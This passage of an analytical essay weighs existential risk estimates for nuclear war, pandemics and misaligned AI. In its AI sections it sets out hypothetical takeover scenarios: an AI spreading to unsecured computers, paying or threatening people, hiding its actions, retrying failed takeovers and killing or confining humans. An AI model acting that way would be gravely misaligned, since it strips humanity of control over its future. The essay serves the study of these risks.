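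For an all-out war between Russia and NATO, researchers often assume 150 million tonnes of smoke. Cooling does not increase in proportion to the smoke, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes little difference. The National Academies fitted a curve to the simulations, and it levels off at about 10°C of global cooling. Nearly all the evidence for the upper part of that curve comes from one set of simulations by one team, so other models might give a different limit.

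One of the most disputed points is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Andreev (2026), in *Опасения подтверждаются*, an article for the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, recounts the critics' favourite example, the Kuwait oil fires of 1991. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a local version of nuclear winter that might disrupt the Asian monsoon. The smoke absorbed 75–80% of the sunlight beneath it, but it stayed below about 6,100 metres and soon washed out. The comparison is imperfect because separate burning wells do not merge into a firestorm. Direct evidence is so scarce that researchers recently used a note in the *Enola Gay*'s log to calculate how high the smoke rose over Hiroshima.

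Australia's wildfires in 2020 provide a better test. They put about a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, so smoke from large fires can reach that height without nuclear weapons. But only about 2.5% of it was black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight most strongly, whereas several studies of nuclear war assume that all the smoke would be black carbon. Most of the wildfire smoke rose no higher than 22 kilometres, and it warmed the air around it by less than 4°C. If smoke from burning cities is similar, it will rise less and clear sooner than those studies predict. The wildfire smoke also destroyed ozone through reactions that those studies left out, so the effects of more realistic smoke would not be milder in every respect.

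### How many people would die

According to a recent modelling study that Green reports, more than 5 billion people could eventually die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Most would starve in the model, partly because it assumes that countries would stop trading food. Even after the war between the United States and Russia, as many as 3 billion people would survive.

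Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first described nuclear winter in 1983, gives a bleaker summary in the abstract for a lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He writes that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet", though deaths from environmental change are difficult to predict.

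A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* went further, concluding in October 2026 that nuclear conflict followed by famine carries a risk of extinction within the next 75 years, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity* (Lay, 2026). The commission described the likelihood as low and relied on the same mechanism, in which particles in the upper atmosphere block sunlight and cause famine. A low chance of extinction is compatible with Ord's 2%. It is also compatible with the modelling study, which estimated deaths in particular scenarios and not the chance of something worse.

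The National Academies committee gave no death toll for nuclear war. It did no modelling of its own and did not link any scenario to an outcome, because uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the behaviour of survivors. It considered the climate physics comparatively well understood and the fires, ecosystems and human responses much less so. A United Nations scientific panel is still updating the assessment of nuclear war's effects, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

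### Who could still grow food

The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a nuclear winter. They took food production estimates for 38 island nations and reduced each one by the crop losses from a published model. A country passed if it still produced 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly enough to keep people from losing weight.

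| Country | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | With 27 million tonnes of soot | With 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,227 | 1,854 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,241 | 979 |

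Only the first five countries in the table passed in the worst case. The peer-reviewed version of the paper revised some figures slightly but kept the main conclusions. Australia could feed 85 million people besides its own, and New Zealand's milk powder exports alone would cover about 90% of its people's needs. The five countries have about 32 million people. If everyone else died, there would still be forty times as many survivors as the 800,000 in Rodriguez's most severe disaster, which she thought fairly unlikely to end in extinction.

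A country that fails the test could still feed some of its people. Indonesia falls short by enough food for 44 million people, but it could still feed about 230 million. Even the countries with the worst losses could in principle feed some people. In the model's worst case, China loses 97% of its food calories. If China now grows roughly enough to feed itself, the remaining 3% would support about 40 million people. Rodriguez expected many deaths from violence and famine in such conditions, so the real number would probably be lower. For humanity to go extinct, the number of survivors would have to fall to almost zero in every country at once.

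The worst case may also be too pessimistic. Boyd and Wilson cite another estimate of about 30 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 million. In the model, 27 million tonnes of soot cuts calories by about 59% in China and the United States, 30% in France and 73% in Russia. That would be the worst famine in history, but large populations would remain on every inhabited continent.

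This premise is well supported as far as extinction goes. Its main weakness is that the crop figures assume farmers would still have fuel and would share their harvests fairly.

### Whether the danger would fade

The soot from a nuclear war would dim the sunlight for about 7 to 10 years, according to the studies that the National Academies reviewed, and temperatures would take a few years longer to recover. The soot would not pursue survivors as an enemy could, and it would stop threatening them once it thinned.

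Some damage would last longer. In one simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot, the world loses as much as 75% of its ozone, and ultraviolet radiation at the ground rises about eight years after the war, when the sky is clearing and survivors most need good harvests. Some researchers have suggested that a very large amount of soot could set off an ice age lasting about a century, because snow and sea ice reflect sunlight and keep the surface cold. That is short compared with the several thousand years that rebuilding might take anyway, but food stocks would run out long before it ended, so survivors would have to keep farming or fishing throughout.

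The war might also continue, as Aird feared. A well-fed island would be an attractive target, but any attacker would need ships, fuel and a functioning chain of command.

### Whether industry would survive in New Zealand or Australia

Ord thinks New Zealand and south-east Australia would avoid the worst of a nuclear winter because they are coastal. He told Wiblin and colleagues that New Zealand might be unable to buy new microprocessors from China but could otherwise carry on as an industrial society. If he is right, a nuclear war would not cause a global collapse, so there would be no need to ask whether civilization could start again.

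Boyd and Wilson disagree. They accept that New Zealand could grow enough food, but think it might be unable to harvest, process and transport it. The country has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel. It moves food almost entirely by road, and only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric. It also imports lubricating oil, tyre rubber, valves, fertilizer and most spare parts, and often flies in specialists to repair essential machinery. As stocks ran out and parts broke, one failure would cause others. Boyd and Wilson think the country could end up farming at about an eighteenth-century level, without industry or digital technology.

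Green's account of the 1987 study supports this. The study drew on more than 300 people and organizations, who described what they would face in their own fields. Rough estimates at the time suggested that losing northern markets could immediately cut employment by 40–50%. Only 4% of the public named the loss of trade among the most serious consequences of nuclear war, while 46% named fallout. New Zealand has since become more dependent on electronic payments and imported diesel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from any explosion.

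Australia produces more than three times the energy it uses, manufactures more than New Zealand and came first in Boyd and Wilson's comparison of thirteen measures of resilience. But its alliance with the United States and the intelligence facility at Pine Gap make it a more likely target than New Zealand, and refugees or invaders could reach it more easily. The two countries might be able to help each other, with Australia supplying energy and manufactured goods. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) recommends closer cooperation with Australia, stockpiles of critical supplies and fuel made from local crops, but still calls the collapse of trade and supply chains New Zealand's greatest vulnerability.

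Industry might still survive. Boyd told the University of Otago that New Zealand could preserve an industrial society, but that doing so was "not 'plug-and-play'" and would take years of planning. People would also adapt. A government short of fuel would probably reserve diesel for farms and food lorries. A country with a large food surplus could also waste some of it without going short.

Loss of trade nevertheless weakens the survivor argument more than loss of food does. Harvest losses would vary widely by place, so some places would be spared, but a breakdown in trade would hit every surviving industrial society at the same time and for the same reason. Additional refuges, such as the South American countries Green mentions, therefore improve the odds of human survival more than the odds that industry survives.

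The effect of Boyd and Wilson's findings on the risk budget depends on how collapse is defined. Under Ord's definition, an eighteenth-century farming society has not collapsed. The findings undermine his claim that New Zealand would keep most of its technology, but they give little reason to think that a war would return people everywhere to life before farming. They matter much more if collapse means the loss of industry, because the survivors would then have to industrialize again.

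Suppose a full-scale war has a 30% chance of ending industry everywhere, and survivors then have a 20% chance of never regaining it. Such a war would have a 6% chance of causing permanent loss, and with Ord's 5% chance of war the nuclear entry becomes 0.3%, three times his figure. Nobody has good evidence for the 30% or the 20%. In *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, Aird thought economic and technological recovery from a collapse was probably more than 50% likely, which is consistent with a chance of failure well above 20%.

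### What Ord's 2% mostly covers

Ord expected to find a higher risk from nuclear war when he began researching *The Precipice*. He lowered his estimate mainly because none of the people then working on nuclear winter suggested it could cause extinction, and when asked, they did not see how it could. He thought they would be the most likely to hold extreme views about it. Sagan, who died in 1996, had believed that extinction was possible.

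This evidence is useful but indirect, because most of these researchers study smoke, climate or crops, and whether the last survivors could stay alive depends partly on human behaviour. Few researchers work on the subject. Toon contrasts the thousands of scientific papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs with the tens on the possible results of a nuclear war, and says that no US federal agency has set up a research programme on the subject in 40 years.

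Ord kept the 2% mainly to account for effects missing from the models. He noted that 38 years passed between the first nuclear weapons and the first suggestion of nuclear winter, so there may be other effects nobody has thought of. He also worried that filling the upper atmosphere with soot, an unprecedented change, could have consequences that current models do not include.

He was also thinking of future arsenals, and saw nothing that would rule out another arms race producing ten or a hundred times as many weapons. A country that expected to lose 99% of its missiles in a surprise attack, for example, might build a hundred times as many so that enough would survive. With arsenals of that size, fallout could become an extinction risk by itself, and the reassuring calculations for New Zealand would no longer apply.

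Better measurements of urban smoke could reduce the uncertainty about nuclear winter, but not the uncertainty about how many warheads countries will have in 2090. The smaller size of plausible wars today supports a low estimate for now, but Toon points out that stockpiles have begun to grow again. Ord's estimate covers a century, so it has to include the risk of wars fought with arsenals that do not yet exist.

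### Natural pandemics

Humans have survived natural risks of every kind for about 2,000 centuries, which is one reason to accept Ord's low figure for natural pandemics. If the total natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about 2 in a billion.

| Natural extinction risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
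| 1% | 0.0000002% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 37% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 82% |

Ord concludes from this record that the total natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. Since that total includes asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards, the risk from natural disease must be lower.

Ord acknowledged that the record is a less exact guide to pandemics than to asteroids, because people have changed the conditions in which disease spreads. Some of these changes have made people less safe, while others have made them safer, including antibiotics, quarantine, the understanding that germs cause disease, and the spread of people to many more places. Ord could not say how these changes balance out, but he thought the risk remained roughly the same.

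The other kind of evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host is an advantage only if it helps them spread. No natural process selects for a disease that kills everyone. In the worst known case, diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the local population, but some people survived.

Humanity's long survival does not show that civilization is equally safe. Ord points out that cities and writing have existed for only about 50 centuries, which by the same method rules out only risks above about 2% per century. Industry has existed for about two centuries, which rules out only risks above about 50%. The case against a permanent collapse therefore has to rest on the survivor argument. That argument is stronger for a pandemic than for a nuclear war in one respect, because disease does not burn cities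 or darken the sky, so survivors would have working farms, machines and libraries, and a normal climate.

Islands can also close their borders to a disease, so researchers have proposed New Zealand as a refuge from extreme pandemics. Boyd and Wilson now think that some of this research, including their own, paid too little attention to trade. If a pandemic stopped the rest of the world from producing fuel and spare parts, islands that kept the disease out would still struggle to run their tractors.

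In Lay's account, the Lancet commission made a similar distinction between natural and deliberate outbreaks. It listed natural pandemics as a major catastrophic threat, meaning one that could cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life, but not as an extinction risk. It did list the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons, as an extinction risk. A recoverable disaster ranks high on the commission's list but very low on Ord's, because the commission's main measure counts lost years of healthy life whether or not society recovers.

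### Engineered pandemics

Ord discussed three possible sources of an engineered pandemic with Wiblin and colleagues:

- Scientists studying how diseases become more dangerous might release one by accident. Ord thinks this accounts for little of the risk, because the altered disease would still be fairly similar to the natural one and would have great difficulty killing everyone.
- A state might develop a disease for war. States have more resources than anyone else and do try to make diseases much worse. But, as Koehler noted, they would presumably also try to avoid infecting their own people.
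- A person or group might want to kill everyone. Ord calls such people "omnicidal", and guesses that they account for more of the risk over the century than states do.

If people of the last kind account for at least half of his 1 in 30 estimate, the risk from them is at least 1 in 60, which is at least sixteen times his entire estimate for nuclear war.

People can survive a war or a natural disease in places it misses by chance, but an attacker who wants to kill everyone has a reason to look for those places. A closed border protects an island only if nobody deliberately carries the disease across it. An attacker who learned of survivors could also try again, so the danger may not fade. Food supplies and intact machinery could help survivors rebuild, but they offer no protection against such attacks.

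Engineered pandemics are therefore an exception to the pattern. Most of the risk in their entry in Ord's table comes from people who would be trying to cause extinction. The part due to accidents fits the collapse pattern better, since no one would be trying to kill the survivors. Ord did not divide the entry between extinction and unrecoverable collapse, and said only that the balance between the two varies by risk.

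Ord considers groups that want to kill everyone the least powerful of the three sources at present, and his estimate depends on their becoming more capable. In biology, methods that first required a Nobel-level scientist have come within reach of students in about a year. He thinks this could make the number of people with access to dangerous methods thousands or millions of times larger, which would raise the chance that one of them has this very rare motive. The estimate should be lower if laboratories and governments restrict access successfully, or if defences improve as fast as the methods of attack.

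The public evidence behind the entry for engineered pandemics is also harder to check than whether New Zealand has enough diesel, because the strongest arguments that an engineered disease could kill everyone may never be published. Ord said he had held back "quite a lot" when writing about the worst possibilities, since a description of how a disease could reach every survivor might help someone make one. He did not think people should simply trust those who claim to have seen alarming evidence, and called this a real problem for the debate.

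## Why misaligned AI is scored as extinction or permanent disempowerment

A misaligned AI might hunt down survivors, as might a person who wants to kill everyone, but it could also destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone. If AI systems took control of the world and left eight billion people alive, those people might never decide anything important again. Their chances of regaining control would depend little on harvests, coal or the number of survivors.

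### Forms of disempowerment

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control of their future for good. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Dung uses the term more broadly and counts extinction as a kind of disempowerment. He argues in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, which leaves open whether anyone would survive.

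Control could pass to misaligned AI in three ways:

- In a sudden takeover without survivors, AI systems seize power and everyone dies, during the takeover or because of what the systems do afterwards. This is extinction.
- In a sudden takeover with survivors, the AI systems hold effectively all power, and people live on wherever and however the systems allow.
- In a gradual loss of control, no AI has to seize anything. Companies, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions because AI does them better or more cheaply, until people can no longer take them back.

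Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gradual disempowerment by how people end up living. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today because they own shares or receive state payments, but AI systems make most decisions and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to human needs. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, though the people living through it might see only rapid growth and better public services.

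A dictator or small group using AI to rule forever is a different case from misaligned AI, because the AI does what its operators want. Better methods of making AI obey would not prevent this outcome and might help bring it about. Most people could be as powerless as after an AI takeover, but the rulers would still be human, with human values and quarrels.

Ord's table does not clearly separate the two cases. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he warns in his discussion of unaligned AI that the builders may be trying to win wars or maximize profits instead of serving human values. He also lists dystopias among the "other human-caused risks". Adding a line for AI-backed tyranny to his table may therefore count it a second or third time.

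### What Ord's 1 in 10 measures

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He explained that even an AI that had gone badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, because humans would be the most interesting thing it had access to, possibly in the whole reachable universe. But it would use them to pursue its own goal rather than let them pursue theirs. Ord counts that as an existential catastrophe, so his 1 in 10 estimate is the chance of humans losing control of the future, whether or not people die.

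Ord reached the figure by comparing humans with other animals. Humans control the future of life on Earth, and blackbirds and orangutans do not, because humans have unusual abilities to think, communicate and work together. Anything with greater abilities of this kind could take that control from them. Ord saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humans would go on "calling the shots", and thought a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that they would not could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. He settled on 20%, partly because alignment researchers find their problem so hard.

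Koehler suggested that an obvious danger might be somewhat less likely to happen, because nobody would switch on a machine certain to ruin them. Ord replied that countries built nuclear weapons knowing what they could do. He also expected developers to disagree about the risk. If some put it at 50% and others at 2%, the most optimistic would be the ones to go ahead.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be very different from his 10%, because the figure is so uncertain that little evidence is needed to change it by a factor of five.

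### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In a *New York Times* profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), Yudkowsky gives the reporter a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. In an online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that its title does not express complete certainty, but they treat survival as a niche possibility.

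Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would die as a side effect of AI using the world's resources, so the argument does not depend on an AI that hates people. In his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI indifferent to life could burn plants and animals as fuel, or surround the Sun to capture its energy, which would freeze the Earth. It would also have a reason to remove people in particular, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build another that could become its rival.

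Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars replaced them. The remaining horses are alive largely because some people like them. An AI might keep people alive for the same reason, but Soares thinks making it care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%. His main reason is that an AI would give up very little by sparing them. Keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month, and he estimated that the extra resources it could gain by killing people are between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. By his figures, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, strangers and gods they doubt exist.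 Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could therefore outweigh the gain from killing them.

Christiano worries more about conflict. AI systems at war with each other might be unable to risk a month's delay, and a relatively weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. Soares thinks one AI system would gain a decisive advantage too quickly for a long war. He concedes that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it would then build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals.

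Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives a numerical estimate for each cause of death, assuming that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power.

| Why people die | Toll | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run industry destroys the human habitat | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI has goals that involve killing people or remaking them against their will | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
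| Killing people helps the AI win or keep power | 25% of people die on average, if industry has not already killed everyone | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if it kills every human within 300 years. People who live under AI rule for a thousand years and then die out count as survivors in his estimate. His 25% figure also excludes power that AI systems acquire through payment or trade and mostly honest dealing, so it does not cover a gradual loss of control.

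The result depends mostly on how likely the AI is to have some motive for sparing people. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that it has at least a small one, either because it cares a little itself or because someone it trades with does, such as an alien civilization it meets later. He then allows about a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AI might be too impatient, be locked in an industrial race, or never act on such a minor goal. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the industrial expansion.

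One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with the midpoint of that range, 12.5%, and keeping the rest cuts the 70% to 10%. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky therefore differ largely over one psychological trait of a system that does not exist yet. Christiano's argument strongly supports the claim that a weak motive would be enough, but it cannot show that the AI would have one.

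If all of Ord's 10% comes from takeovers, the disagreement changes how it is divided between extinction and permanent disempowerment, but not the total. Greenblatt's estimate implies a 2.5% chance of extinction and a 7.5% chance of permanent disempowerment, while Yudkowsky and Soares's view of what follows a takeover implies that almost all of the 10% is extinction. Greenblatt thinks it should probably change few decisions whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%.

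### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

In a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to. Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human as extinction and did not consider collapse.

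The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change:

- Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.
- A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
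- Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organize their production on an industrial scale without being stopped.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but cannot be ruled out. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, and persuade people to help it and hide its actions. It would also need to keep operating after society collapsed, because the team expected the initial disaster to leave survivors. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports the study's overall judgment that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

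These findings count against quick extinction through weapons or disease. They count less against the cause Greenblatt considers most likely, in which an AI already has full control and its industry gradually destroys the human habitat, and they provide little evidence about disempowerment. In the RAND study, 800,000 survivors are a reason for hope because they could repopulate the Earth. But if an AI still controlled the planet, they could repopulate it without ever regaining control of their future.

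### The case that the loss would be permanent

In the survivor argument for nuclear war, the disaster misses some places, loses its force and leaves people free to rebuild. The case for treating an AI takeover as permanent denies all three. It can be set out as five premises:

1. The AI acts with intent, so it works to gain control and keep it.
2. It can reach people anywhere.
3. It does not fade with time.
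4. It can prevent a comeback.
5. What it does with the future has little value.

#### Intent and failed takeovers

Wiblin pointed out that a disease has great trouble reaching the last 1% of people, such as those in remote places or on nuclear submarines, while an AI could be trying to spread. Ord agreed only that the later steps are easier to imagine "at some very high level". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) considers it unsettled whether a misaligned AI that tried to overthrow humanity would succeed.

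Greenblatt warns that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, especially if there were many rogue AI systems and one of them would benefit from a pandemic. Such a disaster might be worse than any war in history, but if people defeated the AI and rebuilt, it would add nothing to an existential risk budget.

The usual reply is that AI systems could keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 14 succeeded would be 51%. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one would alert people and might lead governments to shut down similar systems. Later systems could also learn from the failure what to avoid.

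RAND has also studied a partial takeover. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise in which participants had to respond to an AI that controlled robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. They thought success would depend on work done before the crisis, including tougher infrastructure, faster ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan. People might therefore defeat a partial takeover, but could not count on improvising a defence.

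#### Reach

An AI could gain power without robots by influencing people. Ord notes that Stalin and Hitler each rose from one person to control a significant fraction of the world's military power, mostly in this way. He imagines an AI spreading to millions of unsecured computers and paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it. It might build something like a criminal underworld and grow as powerful as a country, and then it would be "almost impossible to eradicate".

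The isolated communities in RAND's study are a good reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone, but they don't count much against permanent disempowerment. A few thousand people on a remote island would not control humanity's future if an AI controlled everything else. Their survival would matter mainly if the AI later disappeared.

#### Dependence on people

Software can last as long as something keeps copying it, whereas soot from a nuclear war falls out of the sky within years and an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. But AI runs on chips and electricity, and people still do much of the work of supplying both. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand might struggle to run its tractors without imported parts, and an advanced chip factory depends on far more suppliers than a tractor. An AI that caused a global collapse before machines could run industry would probably destroy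 its means of survival. Anyone left alive would then be in much the same position as the survivors of a nuclear war.

A capable AI could avoid this mistake by keeping the workers alive or waiting until it no longer needed them. Dependence on people is therefore a stronger objection to quick extinction than to a takeover. An AI that had taken over would still leave people some power while it depended on them, because the workers who supplied its electricity could cut it off. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An AI regime would escape this limit only when machines could do the policing and the maintenance.

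That might take some time even after superintelligence arrives. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord compared a superintelligence trained in a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who could be the best applicant for any entry-level job but would lack decades of experience. He thought it might take six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. He was talking about how fast AI would change the economy, but the same delay could leave a new AI regime dependent on experienced people.

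#### Preventing a comeback

Soares argues that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a rival AI. A commenter on his essay replied that even several superintelligent "AI police" per human would use few resources compared with the food and energy humans use. They disagree about whether people would live, but in both cases people would get no other chance while the AI stayed in power.

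The regime might not last forever. Suppose that in each century it has a constant chance b of breaking down, and the people living under it have a constant chance e of dying out. By the same reasoning as for survivors of a collapse, the chance that people outlive the regime is b / (b + e).

| Chance per century that the regime breaks down (b) | Chance per century that people die out (e) | Chance that people outlive the regime |
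|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

A regime with a 1% chance of breaking down each century would last about 10,000 years on average, but a human population facing only natural risks would almost always outlive it. The loss is permanent only if the regime is extraordinarily stable or extremely dangerous to live under. MacAskill and Assadi's argument about AI-enforced lock-in supports the first possibility, and Soares's argument supports the second.

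Even if people outlived the regime, they might not recover, because a second AI could take over or the first could have used up the Earth's resources before it failed. If people regained control after only half of all breakdowns, the 99% in the table would fall to about 50%. The loss can be enormous even if it is not certain to be permanent, as in Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a small chance of escape. But Ord's 20% has no separate factor for a regime that breaks down, so a reader who thinks a breakdown is likely has reason to use a lower number.

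#### The value of an AI-controlled future

Survivors of an AI takeover might live well, because Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. But people might be left with only that tiny fraction. Someone who counts what humanity could do with the resources of space would say that people confined to Earth had lost almost everything, while someone who counts only life on Earth might judge the loss very differently. A comfortable reserve for a billion people could, if it lasted, hold all of the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's rough estimate, though the people in it would have lost their freedom to choose another future.

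A critic commenting on Soares's essay argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares doubts they would still feel that way on reflection.

Another objection is that the AI's own civilization might be valuable, which depends on whether machine successors have experiences worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they have no prejudice against non-human minds and share the hope for a future enriched by technology, but expect a rush to superintelligence to ruin that hope and kill the people alive today. Their reply is partly a prediction about what the AI would do and partly a judgment about which futures are worth having, so critics can dispute the fifth premise on either ground.

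#### Disasters that leave no AI in control

The argument for permanence applies only if AI systems remain in control. Suppose an AI helps a terrorist make a pathogen, gives a false warning that starts a nuclear war, or shuts down power grids and is then switched off. Survivors would face a pandemic, a nuclear winter or a ruined economy, and their chance of recovery would be the same as if people alone had caused the disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki's demand for separate evidence of permanence is strongest in these cases. An estimate of AI risk should include these disasters only when they lead to extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

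### Why a gradual loss might be permanent

People could gradually lose control even if no AI plans to take over, so this scenario needs a different argument for permanence. Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI takes over that work, people lose much of their ability to steer the systems, and the systems have less incentive to serve them.

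In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can spend because they earn money from work. If AI did most of the work, household income would depend on owning capital or receiving state payments, and companies might profit more from serving other AI-run companies than from serving people.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the affected governments to those of "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or other outside sources. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. It could also automate its police and army, so that soldiers could no longer refuse orders and protesters could no longer threaten to make the country ungovernable.

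A healthy system might not be able to safely correct a failing one. The state could redistribute income, for example, but people who relied on it for everything they had would have less power to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Anyone who refused to use AI would risk losing to competitors who used it. By the time most people wanted to reverse the change, they might have no labour, taxes or military service left to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for this outcome, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

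The most detailed objection is that people would fight back much earlier. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the danger but omits feedback that would slow it. People react to what they believe a technology will do, sometimes long before it does it. Just as fear that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it, the belief that AI will make people powerless could produce mass movements, bans or conflict between countries. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or change suddenly.

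This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness. It is less reassuring about where the slide would end, because resistance has to succeed in every major country or at least keep AI-run competitors from winning. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice the problem but struggle to coordinate. Jedlička also thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from social reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, including conflict, as well as from the technology itself. Gradual disempowerment might then become less likely and war more likely, but a war would count as an unrecoverable collapse only if it met the usual test.

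### Updating Ord's 50%

In 2020, Ord put the chance of smarter-than-human AI within a century at 50%. In the July 2026 interview, he told Wiblin that his median date for "transformative AI" was 2038. He defined this as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He now gives a 50% chance within about twelve years, for a standard at least as demanding as his 2020 standard.

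Ord thought it might not take that long. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, or even that a company had already built it in secret, though he considered both unlikely. By then, an AI system had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Ord was impressed that the proof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. He still expected the best models to make at least one blatant error in an hour of conversation. He thought they might not be getting much more accurate, only better at avoiding mistakes that users can detect.

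A median date does not determine how likely transformative AI is by 2120, the end of the period his table covers. If the annual chance stayed constant, the probability that it had not yet arrived would halve every twelve years, and the probability of arrival would pass 99% well before 2120. If the probability of non-arrival instead halved only each time the waiting time doubled, after 12, 24, 48 and 96 years, the probability of arrival by the early 2120s would still be about 94%.

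| Chance that the AI arrives | Existential risk if 10% of arrivals end in lost control | If 20% do (Ord's 2020 figure) | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 94% | 9.4% | 18.8% | 28.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

If Ord's second factor stays the same, raising the first to 94% produces most of the doubling that certainty would. This calculation uses his published numbers and is not his own revised estimate.

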